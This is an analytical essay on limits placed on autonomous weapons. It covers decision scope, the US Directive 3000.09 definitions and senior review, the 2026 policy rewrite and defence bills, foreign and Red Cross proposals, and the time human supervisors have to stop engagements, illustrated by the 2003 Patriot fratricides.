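# Limits on what autonomous weapons may decide, and whether they hold

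## What an autonomous weapon decides, and what it means to limit it

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. Anti-radiation missiles fly toward the emissions of enemy radars, and close-in defences such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun fire on incoming missiles faster than any sailor could react. Supporters cite that record and the weapons' usefulness where jamming (drowning a signal in noise) cuts the radio link that a remotely piloted weapon needs. The *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, reports that the US government has also argued that automated targeting can strike more accurately and with less harm to civilians. According to the same briefing, about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations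 want a ban, partly because they doubt that the weapons can comply with the law of war.

Commanders normally limit an autonomous weapon to a kind of target, an area or a time window, or they keep a human at a console who can call it off. Whether such limits hold depends a good deal on the weapon. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that older systems caused less worry because the user sat beside the weapon and could switch it off, and because the weapon reacted to something simple, such as a projectile in the sky. Newer weapons move around, cooperate in swarms and use artificial intelligence to recognise more complicated things, so a good record for a ship's gun is evidence mostly about that kind of weapon.

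### Decision scope

Military planners break an attack into a chain of tasks: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A machine can do any of these on its own while people do the rest, so Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, want anyone who calls a weapon autonomous to say which functions they mean. They are much less worried about a drone that follows a truck its pilot has pointed out than about one that searches for trucks itself. They also insist that machines execute processes and never decide anything in the moral sense. Here, "decide" means only that the software takes one branch or another without a person choosing at that moment.

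A weapon's decision scope is the set of possible engagements in which it may use force without asking a human. Each engagement is a combination of target, place, time, number of attacks so far and circumstances. A limit is a rule that removes some of these combinations from the set. If several limits apply, the scope includes only the engagements that all of them allow.

Each kind of limit cuts along one dimension, and each relies on something the weapon can actually check.

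| Dimension | Typical limit | What the weapon checks |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Only air-defence radars | A pattern in a sensor signal |
| Place | A geofence, a boundary in space held in software | The position its navigation system has computed |
| Time | Two hours from launch | Its clock |
| Number | One attack | A count of its own releases, or an empty magazine |
| Circumstances | Only while the radio link works and no supervisor has called a halt | The state of the link, the absence of a stop command |

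A tight limit on one dimension of an autonomous weapon does not limit the others. Lundgren and Wood note that a landmine would count as an autonomous weapon under the usual broad definitions. A landmine stays in one place and explodes once, so it is tightly limited in place and number. But it has no time limit and is triggered by weight on a plate, so it can kill a farmer twenty years after the war.

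The settings alone also do not show how much a weapon might do. Suppose a munition may attack any radar of a certain kind inside a square 20 kilometres on a side. Shrinking the square to 5 kilometres on a side cuts the area sixteenfold, but it removes no targets if all the radars stand on one hill inside the smaller square. A commander needs to know what is in the area to judge how much a limit restricts the weapon.

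The right-hand column of the table matters most for the target dimension. The target class is the category of things a commander means the weapon to attack, such as air-defence radars. The target profile is the sensor pattern that triggers the weapon, perhaps a radio emission in a certain frequency band with a certain pulse rhythm. The two may not match, so the weapon will fly past some air-defence radars that don't fit the profile and, while working as designed, may attack other objects that do. Geofences and time windows have a similar gap. A geofence, for example, applies to the position the weapon has computed, which may differ from its actual position.

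### The American definitions

The most widely used official vocabulary comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days. In November 2026, Lundgren and Wood were still quoting the 2023 wording as the US definition.

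That wording defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements", including when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still find and track potential targets, rank the selected ones, decide when to fire and guide itself to the target, as long as an operator selects the targets.

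Whether a weapon counts as autonomous then depends a good deal on what "specific target group" means. The Department means a discrete group, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, one formation of tanks or one flotilla. It does not mean a general class or type of target, such as a particular model of tank. An operator who designates "those tanks by the river" has therefore selected a target group, but one who designates "any tank of that model" leaves the selection to the weapon, which makes the weapon autonomous however narrow the model.

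The Department also defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects "that commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of US operations. This includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. It defines a failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended or designed. The causes it lists include coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, decoys and spoofing (replacing a signal with a false one that the receiver accepts). A weapon that an enemy has jammed or fooled therefore counts as having failed, even if every part works.

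Journalists and academics more often talk about a human's place in "the loop". The Congressional Research Service matches "human in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "human on the loop" to operator-supervised ones and "human out of the loop" to autonomous ones. This is roughly right, but the phrases are not the Pentagon's. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that "human in the loop" never appears in the policy, and the revision did not add it.

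The phrases "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" mislead. "On" and "out of" sound like alternatives, but under the directive every operator-supervised weapon is also an autonomous weapon. Writers also use the phrases differently. *Warfare* (2026), an introductory entry on lethal autonomous weapons, equates "on the loop" with semi-autonomous and gives the example of a self-aiming rifle that times its own shot at a target a human has selected. Under the directive that rifle is semi-autonomous, so by the usual mapping its human is *in* the loop. The entry also describes a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving in an area and that a commander can turn off, and it classes the gun as out of the loop. The gun is autonomous, but it is also operator-supervised if its design lets someone stop it before unacceptable damage occurs, which presumably requires an off switch that someone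 can reach in time.

The term "out of the loop" is also misleading, because somebody still chose the area, the hour and the target profile. Describing a human as "in the loop" doesn't specify what they knew or how long before the strike they made the choice.

A harder problem is that the Department defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous one by what its users intend. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and security journal Just Security, gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. An Altius can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. The same aircraft could fall into any of the categories, depending on its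 settings and its users' standing orders.

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts, which negotiates over these weapons in Geneva, chose a test of capability instead. The characterisation it adopted on September 4, 2026 covers any system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator. The chair stated for the record that the purpose of the design does not matter, according to a United Nations transcript. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that such a test, read literally, could cover sensors and software that merely might contribute to an attack. But a test of intention can exclude a very capable weapon based only on a promise about how people will use it.

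Decision scope covers what the weapon is permitted to do with its limits in place. The weapon could usually do more if a limit broke, which is why it matters whether limits hold.

The word "operator" can also cause problems. Sari (2026) observes in *Target Selection by AWS* that the directive defines an operator as a person. If targeting software chooses a tank and a simple guided missile flies to it without a person approving the choice, no operator has selected the target. The software and missile together then behave as an autonomous weapon, even though the missile alone looks like an ordinary semi-autonomous one. CSIS wants the Pentagon to rewrite the definition so that it clearly covers such software.

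### Three hard cases

A missile that locks on after launch leaves the ship before its seeker, the sensor in its nose, has detected anything. It flies to where the target is expected to be, then switches on the seeker and homes in on what the seeker finds. The US Department of Defense classes such a missile as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are inside the seeker's acquisition basket, the region it can search when it switches on. Whether the missile homes in on the target people selected therefore depends on their forecast of where that target and other objects will be.

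Much can depend on the forecast. A ship at 30 knots covers 5 nautical miles during a missile's ten-minute flight, so without newer information it could be anywhere in a circle of about 79 square nautical miles. That is harmless on an empty ocean, but in a shipping lane the circle may hold a tanker and two ferries, and the missile relies on its target profile to avoid them. The missile is labeled "semi-autonomous" in both places. The label does not imply that a person picked the individual target, because if the operator selected a particular flotilla, the missile may choose the ship. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) mentions an American anti-ship missile, LRASM, that can select specific targets from a group of vessels.

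A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. A commander can send one to destroy any radar that switches on there, as Israel's Harpy has been able to do since the early 1990s. The commander fixes the class of target, the area and the hours, and the munition picks the radar. Since a class is not a specific target group, the weapon is autonomous. The chair in Geneva made the same distinction between a formation that personnel identified themselves and a category within which the system determines what to engage.

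But suppose reconnaissance has found exactly one radar battery in the area, and the commander launches the munition at it. The mission now has a specific target, so it looks semi-autonomous under the test of intention. The munition, its software and its search box are the same as before, and if a second radar switches on, the munition might attack that one instead. Only the commander's knowledge has changed, and such knowledge goes out of date. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation which aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. It seems hard to call this the same selection, because the drones would have to work out which tanks the commander meant,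 and tanks of that model look much alike to their sensors.

The drone that finishes an attack after its operator has marked the target seems the easiest of the three cases, unless its tracker loses the target. The operator marks a vehicle on the screen, the link drops, and the drone steers itself through the last stretch, a feature that Ukrainian firms now sell. The directive lists terminal guidance onto a selected target as semi-autonomous, which is hard to dispute if the drone hits the marked vehicle. But suppose the vehicle passes behind a barn and the tracker loses it. Aborting would keep to the operator's selection, whereas looking for the best match and attacking it would involve a new identification, and if the match is a different vehicle, the machine has selected it. Manufacturers can sell drones that do either under the same name. Wood and colleagues find that people use "last mile"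 autonomy for two different things: weapons that make the final selection within parameters set in advance, and weapons that take over only when they lose contact with the operator. A buyer would want to know which of these a product is, and what its tracker does after losing the target.

In all three cases the label depends on facts outside the weapon, but the decision scope can at least be written down. The missile's scope is whatever matches the profile inside the basket. The munition's is every matching emitter in the box until the fuel runs out. The drone's is one vehicle, plus anything the tracker could mistake for it. These scopes differ enormously in size, and the two "semi-autonomous" ones are not reliably similar.

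### What "reliably bounded" has to mean

An official or manufacturer who calls a weapon reliably bounded is making three claims, and evidence for one is often presented as if it supported all three.

A weapon can stay within its limit and still attack something its commander did not mean to attack. Suppose a commander wants to destroy air-defence radars, the target profile is a frequency band and a pulse pattern, and an airport's radar fits that profile. The munition destroys the airport's radar without malfunctioning. This is still an unintended engagement, because the directive defines such engagements by what people intended.

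A further question is whether the weapon obeys the limit even against an enemy who adapts. A fault that occurs once in ten thousand flights is rare only until an opponent learns to trigger it at will, and after that its past frequency no longer predicts how often it will occur. The US Department of Defense therefore wants weapons to work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which is much harder than working on a test range.

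The Department's standard for showing this before the weapon is used is "sufficient confidence", and its definition of failure makes clear that it does not expect perfection. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The definition rules out reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking, which is sensible because a weapon that never fires is useless. But it gives no number for an acceptable level, so somebody has to choose one and then produce evidence that the weapon meets it.

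Some limits are much harder to confirm than others. A munition with one warhead cannot attack twice, and anyone can confirm that by looking at it. A geofence takes more work to confirm, and a target profile that a machine has learned from pictures takes still more, because nobody can list everything that will trigger it. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile has an algorithm that can capture fixed targets without the operator in an emergency, and its training used more than 800,000 frames of target images. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many frames would make less than ten hours of film, and they wonder whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill the people inside the vehicles it hits. The comparison is loose because well-chosen stills carry more information than consecutive frames of film, and Wood and colleagues acknowledge that the stills were probably chosen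 with care. A commander would most want to know which other objects the missile would misidentify as tanks, and the number of frames does not show that.

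## What military rules and treaty proposals require

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States that use them must still follow the general law of war, and some have added policies. The most detailed public policy is probably the US Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets conditions on how the US armed forces design, test and approve such weapons. A Pentagon official told the trade publication Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

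### What the 2023 directive demands

Under the directive, developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who thinks that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon but don't have to control it manually. For example, a person could assess the area, decide to launch and leave the rest to the weapon, in which case the judgment would be limited by what that person knew at launch.

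The directive's requirement also concerns what a weapon's design allows. A hurried commander can skip the careful thinking that the design permits, so the directive separately requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

The directive is more concrete about time and place. Testing, training and doctrine must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other constraints that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must terminate the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. Suppose a loitering munition is authorized to attack radars inside a defined area, and a truck-mounted radar leaves that area while the munition is diving at it. The munition must break off or get operator input. If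 jamming has cut the radio link, it must break off, and its designers need to have decided where the live warhead will go next.

The 2012 version of the directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version omits this rule. The omission matters because drones that finish their attacks without a link are far more common now than in 2012. A weapon meant to pick new targets after losing its link is still autonomous by definition and would normally need a special review, so the rule was arguably redundant. But that definition depends on what people intend, which makes it much harder for an engineer to test a weapon against than a design rule.

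The directive also requires that trained operators be able to tell which actions are theirs and which are the machine's, see the state of the system, and switch functions on and off by a clear procedure. Protection against tampering and hacking must be in proportion to the harm that an unintended engagement or an intruder could cause. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unguided munitions, unarmed platforms or mines.

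### The senior review, its exemptions and the waiver

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon after its preliminary design is done and before formal development begins. A second approval by three officials is required before the weapon becomes available for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

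| Subject | What they verify before development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design includes the capabilities people need to exercise it | Controls, doctrine and training have been shown to allow it |
| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within what people intended, or else terminates them or asks | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate item |
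| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have covered realistic conditions, including enemy action, and shown that the software can be corrected quickly |
| Tampering and hacking | The design addresses them | Protections are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

Only the earlier review, when the weapon is still a design, has a separate item for the limits on time and area, which are central to any claim that a weapon is bounded. In the review before fielding, officials have to rely on the general items about testing and training to catch a geofence that doesn't work. A substantially modified weapon has to go through both reviews again.

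Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous ones
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation or a crewed platform by engaging objects, when an attack is time-critical or large enough to saturate the defences
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels by engaging objects
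- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which would presumably include some jammers

The directive gives no reason for exempting supervised local defence, but several seem possible. A missile flying at 300 metres per second that comes over the horizon 20 kilometres away arrives in about 67 seconds. If twelve arrived together, a crew that had to approve every shot would have five to six seconds for each. These weapons also fire at things coming toward them, their targets are mostly machines, and a supervisor can stop the firing. Navies have used such guns and missiles for decades, so a new review of each one by three of the Pentagon's most senior officials might add little.

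These reasons don't fit everything that the exemptions cover. The directive permits attacks on "materiel", meaning military equipment, which includes aircraft with people in them. The exemption for installations extends to networked defences whose weapons are located elsewhere, so a weapon's supervisor may not see what the people under attack see. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles seems the hardest to justify by the standard argument about speed, because it doesn't require the attack to be time-critical or saturating, and there are no lives on board to protect.

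An exempt weapon must still meet the directive's other requirements, including testing and a legal review. Whether a weapon is exempt depends on how the Department intends to use it. Acquisition guidance must require a written record of that determination, and a working group of officials advises on doubtful cases when a military service or agency asks. Commanders need approval to use or modify the weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption.

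When there is an urgent military need, any of the senior officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review and its checklists. The duty to design for human judgment formally remains, but the usual officials no longer check that it is met. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a waiver and give the reason for it, the weapon concerned and the expected duration. They point out that the Pentagon need not report again if it extends a waiver, so one could run for years without anyone in Congress looking at it.

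The public sees much less than the committees do. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review is strict or whether it has stopped any bad weapons.

### The 2026 rewrite

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never been on a fixed revision cycle before. As of early December, no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest that anyone outside the government can examine. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without publishing it. An earlier defence act requires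 it to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, so they could learn of a new text before the public does.

The rewrite's changes are therefore unknown, but the administration has made their direction fairly plain. In a January strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". NSPM-11 refers to eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, which commanders might welcome as much as critics would.

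A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the haste in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards and disrupted reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths, and doubted that anyone could analyse those risks properly in 90 days. He also argued that American forces depend on allies for access to bases and airspace, which an ally might withdraw after an autonomous weapon killed its civilians. An enemy could therefore gain far more by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into such an accident than by destroying it. This gives even officials who care only about military advantage a reason to want limits that hold. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk, and whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory.

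The Pentagon had already clashed with the AI company Anthropic over whether a vendor may restrict military use of its models. In January Hegseth ordered vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company. Anthropic's condition was stricter than the directive, which allows fully autonomous weapons that pass the review. One can reasonably argue that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations a military may carry out, but one can also argue that "lawful" sets few specific limits while no law deals specifically with these weapons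 and the department can rewrite its own policy.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress could turn all or part of the directive into law. It usually sets military policy through the annual National Defense Authorization Act, and both chambers' versions for fiscal 2027 deal with autonomous weapons.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft bill on June 10. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements for the systems. According to the Arms Control Association, the systems must allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, give controllers enough data to monitor them, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also write the existing review process into law, create a repository for failures and near misses, and forbid the use of these technologies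 for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The effect of the Senate text depends on how its supervision requirement is read. If an operator must be able to intervene throughout the mission, every autonomous weapon has to be operator-supervised, and a munition that seeks out radars beyond radio contact would be illegal. If the weapon only needs a radio and a stop command that work when conditions permit, most existing designs would comply. The directive has no general requirement of this kind, so on the strict reading the Senate text would be a large change. It still doesn't explain what human judgment consists of, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out. A supervisor with a good screen and a stop button may not know whether the next target is the right one.

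Basumallik and colleagues observe that the Senate draft does not directly address the waiver either. If Congress passed it as written, officials might have to argue about whether the deputy secretary can still waive a review that the law requires.

The summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* calls for the Pentagon to update its policies on approval, testing, human involvement and auditing within a year. The Pentagon would also need procedures that identify which commanders or operators are responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force.

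The House draft also extends beyond weapons to software that supports or recommends decisions about force, which would include programs that develop target lists or match weapons to targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said this would be a big change, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said the department had used a lot of such software to plan strikes in the war in Iran. Members of a human planning staff have different expertise and check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its plan. The extension would partly close the gap that arises when software picks a target and an ordinary guided missile flies to it.

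Neither version seems to have become law yet. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate committee sent its own bill, S. 4784, to the full chamber on June 15. The two chambers must agree on a single text before it can become law, and they may drop or rewrite any of these provisions.

### Britain, NATO and China

The British position resembles the American one. In its 2022 policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating parameters beforehand. Britain also says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. The two statements are consistent only if a weapon with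 preset parameters does not count as "fully" autonomous, though it may well be autonomous by the American definition. In 2023 a House of Lords committee complained that the government had no operational definition of autonomous weapons and recommended that it adopt one.

NATO has no equivalent of the American review. Its 2021 strategy on artificial intelligence contains six principles for responsible use, which apply to office software as well as weapons. Governability, the principle most relevant to limits, includes appropriate interaction between humans and machines, and the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles set no thresholds for these requirements, and members are responsible for applying them.

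China's 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks proposes a narrow ban. It divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable kinds. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, works without human intervention through its whole task, cannot be terminated once started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, as the wording suggests, then any weapon with an off switch would be exempt, and the ban would cover almost nothing that a competent army would want.

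The paper's description of acceptable weapons is much more demanding. They must always be under human control, and humans must be able to suspend them at any time. A munition that searches for radars while out of radio contact doesn't meet these requirements, but it isn't unacceptable either, because it attacks only one kind of target and doesn't learn. Most of the weapons that governments argue about fall between China's two categories, so it is hard to tell what China would have to give up under its own proposal.

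### The Red Cross proposal and the Geneva talks

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of war, set out the best-known proposal for binding limits. It wants states to agree on two prohibitions and to regulate every other autonomous weapon.

One of the ICRC's proposed prohibitions covers unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC argues that someone who does not know what will trigger a weapon cannot direct it at a lawful target. The prohibition could apply to some weapons whose target profile comes from machine learning, but the proposal contains no test for how much understanding is sufficient.

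The ICRC's other proposed prohibition covers weapons designed or used to apply force against people. The ICRC objects partly on ethical grounds to leaving a decision about a person's life to a sensor and a program. Its practical argument is that the law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and this protection depends on behaviour and context that sensors read badly, whereas a tank's status as a target is more constant. The prohibition would still allow a weapon to attack a tank with a crew inside.

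For the remaining weapons the ICRC proposes a combination of limits:

- on targets, for example only objects that are military by nature, such as warships, which would exclude a bridge that becomes a lawful target because of how an army is using it
- on duration, area and scale, so that a human can judge each specific attack
- on situations, for example only places where there are no civilians
- on the role of humans, who must be able to supervise effectively and to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time

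Some treaty proposals would rule out weapons that the American directive permits. One example is a sentry gun that guards a base, fires at people and has a supervisor with an off switch. The directive does not exempt it from senior review, because it targets people rather than materiel, but the senior officials could approve it. The ICRC would prohibit it outright. The difference is much smaller for a radar-hunting munition over open sea, and probably depends on whether a supervisor can reach it.

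States discuss such proposals mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which they can add protocols on particular weapons. In their May 2023 report, the governmental experts there agreed by consensus that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of operations. These limits cover most of the dimensions on the ICRC's list. But the phrase "when necessary" lets each state decide when they apply.

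The experts' mandate was to draft elements of a possible instrument, without settling whether it would be binding, and to report to the convention's review conference, due in November 2026. The convention's parties work by consensus, so a single state can block a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Many governments that want a treaty have therefore also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that set up further consultations in New York. Even if an Assembly majority started negotiations, Russia or the United States could still refuse to join the resulting treaty.

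### A flexible standard or fixed limits

The main dispute is over whether a flexible standard such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" restrains weapons better than fixed legal limits do.

Defenders of the flexible standard say that weapons and battlefields differ too much for a single rule. A person should probably approve each strike in a city, but requiring this of a ship's crew under missile attack could get them killed. A flexible standard can require more in the city than at sea, whereas a fixed limit tends to be too loose for one or too tight for the other. Fixed limits also become outdated. The retired Air Force general Bill Bender, who favours oversight by Congress, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge would be to loosen restrictions quickly enough as AI improves. To address this, Basumallik and colleagues sensibly suggest letting a detailed statute expire after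 one or two years so that Congress has to revisit it.

Critics reply that the officials who decide what is "appropriate" often want the weapon. The same department writes the standard, applies it, can waive the review and declines to discuss the results. The president can also order a rewrite in three months, as in NSPM-11. A treaty or statute is harder to change under pressure, which is most of its value, since the pressure to loosen limits will be greatest during a war. Other states would also find it much easier to accuse an army of breaking a fixed rule, such as a treaty ban on using a weapon against people, than to prove that its commanders exercised too little judgment.

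But the contrast is less sharp than the two camps suggest. The ICRC's proposal sets no limit on hours or square kilometres, and "unpredictable" needs as much interpretation as "appropriate". Its firmest rules are the ban on targeting people and, if states adopted the examples it gives, the restriction to objects that are military by nature and the exclusion of places with civilians. Even these would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone targets vehicles or people may depend on its software, which an army can replace overnight.

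Fixed limits seem most useful for stable properties of the weapon, such as how long its fuel lasts or how many warheads it carries, because outsiders can check those. They work less well for conditions around the weapon. Even if a treaty limited every mission to two hours and a 5-kilometre box, a commander would still have to find out whether a school bus would cross the box during that time.

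## Human supervisors who can stop the weapon

Unlike limits set before launch, a human supervisor can react to something nobody foresaw, such as an airliner that strays into a battle. But the supervisor has to recognise the weapon's mistake and stop the weapon before it does any damage, and with some weapons there are only seconds to do this.

### The time budget

A supervised engagement begins when the weapon selects a target and shows its choice on a screen. The supervisor must notice this, work out what the object is, decide whether the attack should go ahead and press the right control. The stop command must then reach the weapon, and the weapon must respond. Supervision works only if

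*time to notice + understand + decide + act + deliver the command < time left*

A supervisor's time to stop an engagement runs from when it appears on the screen to the last moment a stop command can still prevent harm. With a gun, that last moment is when it fires, but with a guided missile it can be later, because some crews can abort a missile in flight.

Suppose a ship detects eight incoming missiles at a distance of 24 kilometres. At 300 metres per second, they arrive in 80 seconds, but the ship has to fire well before impact. If its interceptors must launch by the time the missiles are 9 kilometres away, one supervisor checking the missiles in turn has 50 seconds for all eight, or about 6 seconds each.

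A careful check might take 35 seconds: 5 to notice, 15 to understand, 10 to decide and 5 to act and deliver the command. At that pace, the supervisor finishes one check before the launch deadline and is partway through another. The weapon's default determines what happens to the remaining missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both defaults in the US Army's Patriot air defence system, which Hawley worked on as an Army psychologist for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, so missiles get through when the supervisor runs out of time. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, so it can fire at targets the supervisor has not checked. Commanders who expect a heavy attack have a strong reason to choose automatic mode, even though that is when the supervisor can check the least.

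Some weapons leave far less time than this. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems and found that several short-range ones, including the Goalkeeper and the Pantsir-S1, reportedly need only about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. A supervisor may have longer in practice, for example if other sensors have given warning of an attack. But if the weapon's own detection is the first warning, the supervisor doesn't have time for a 35-second check.

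### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. These shootdowns are probably the best-documented failures of supervision over a highly automated weapon.

Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With so many friendly flights, even very accurate software raises many false alarms. If it mistook just one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine correct ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be wrong. Nobody has published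 Patriot's true error rate, but two of its eleven engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the fullest public account. As the Tornado began its descent, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not only those Iraq was known to have.

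The crew then sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer because its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The crew also could not see the wider air picture, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and the battery could reach its headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

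The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired, which complied with the rules of engagement for self-defence. The British board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to the British account, the crew launched the missile, so they seem to have approved a wrong recommendation rather than failed to veto an attack already under way. The human check still failed, because nearly everything the crew knew about the object came from the system they were supposed to be checking.

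After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On April 2, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only for the batteries to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18 while searching for the missile.

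The standby procedure was a sensible idea, but it turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him because he had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks the board judged him in hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an F-18.

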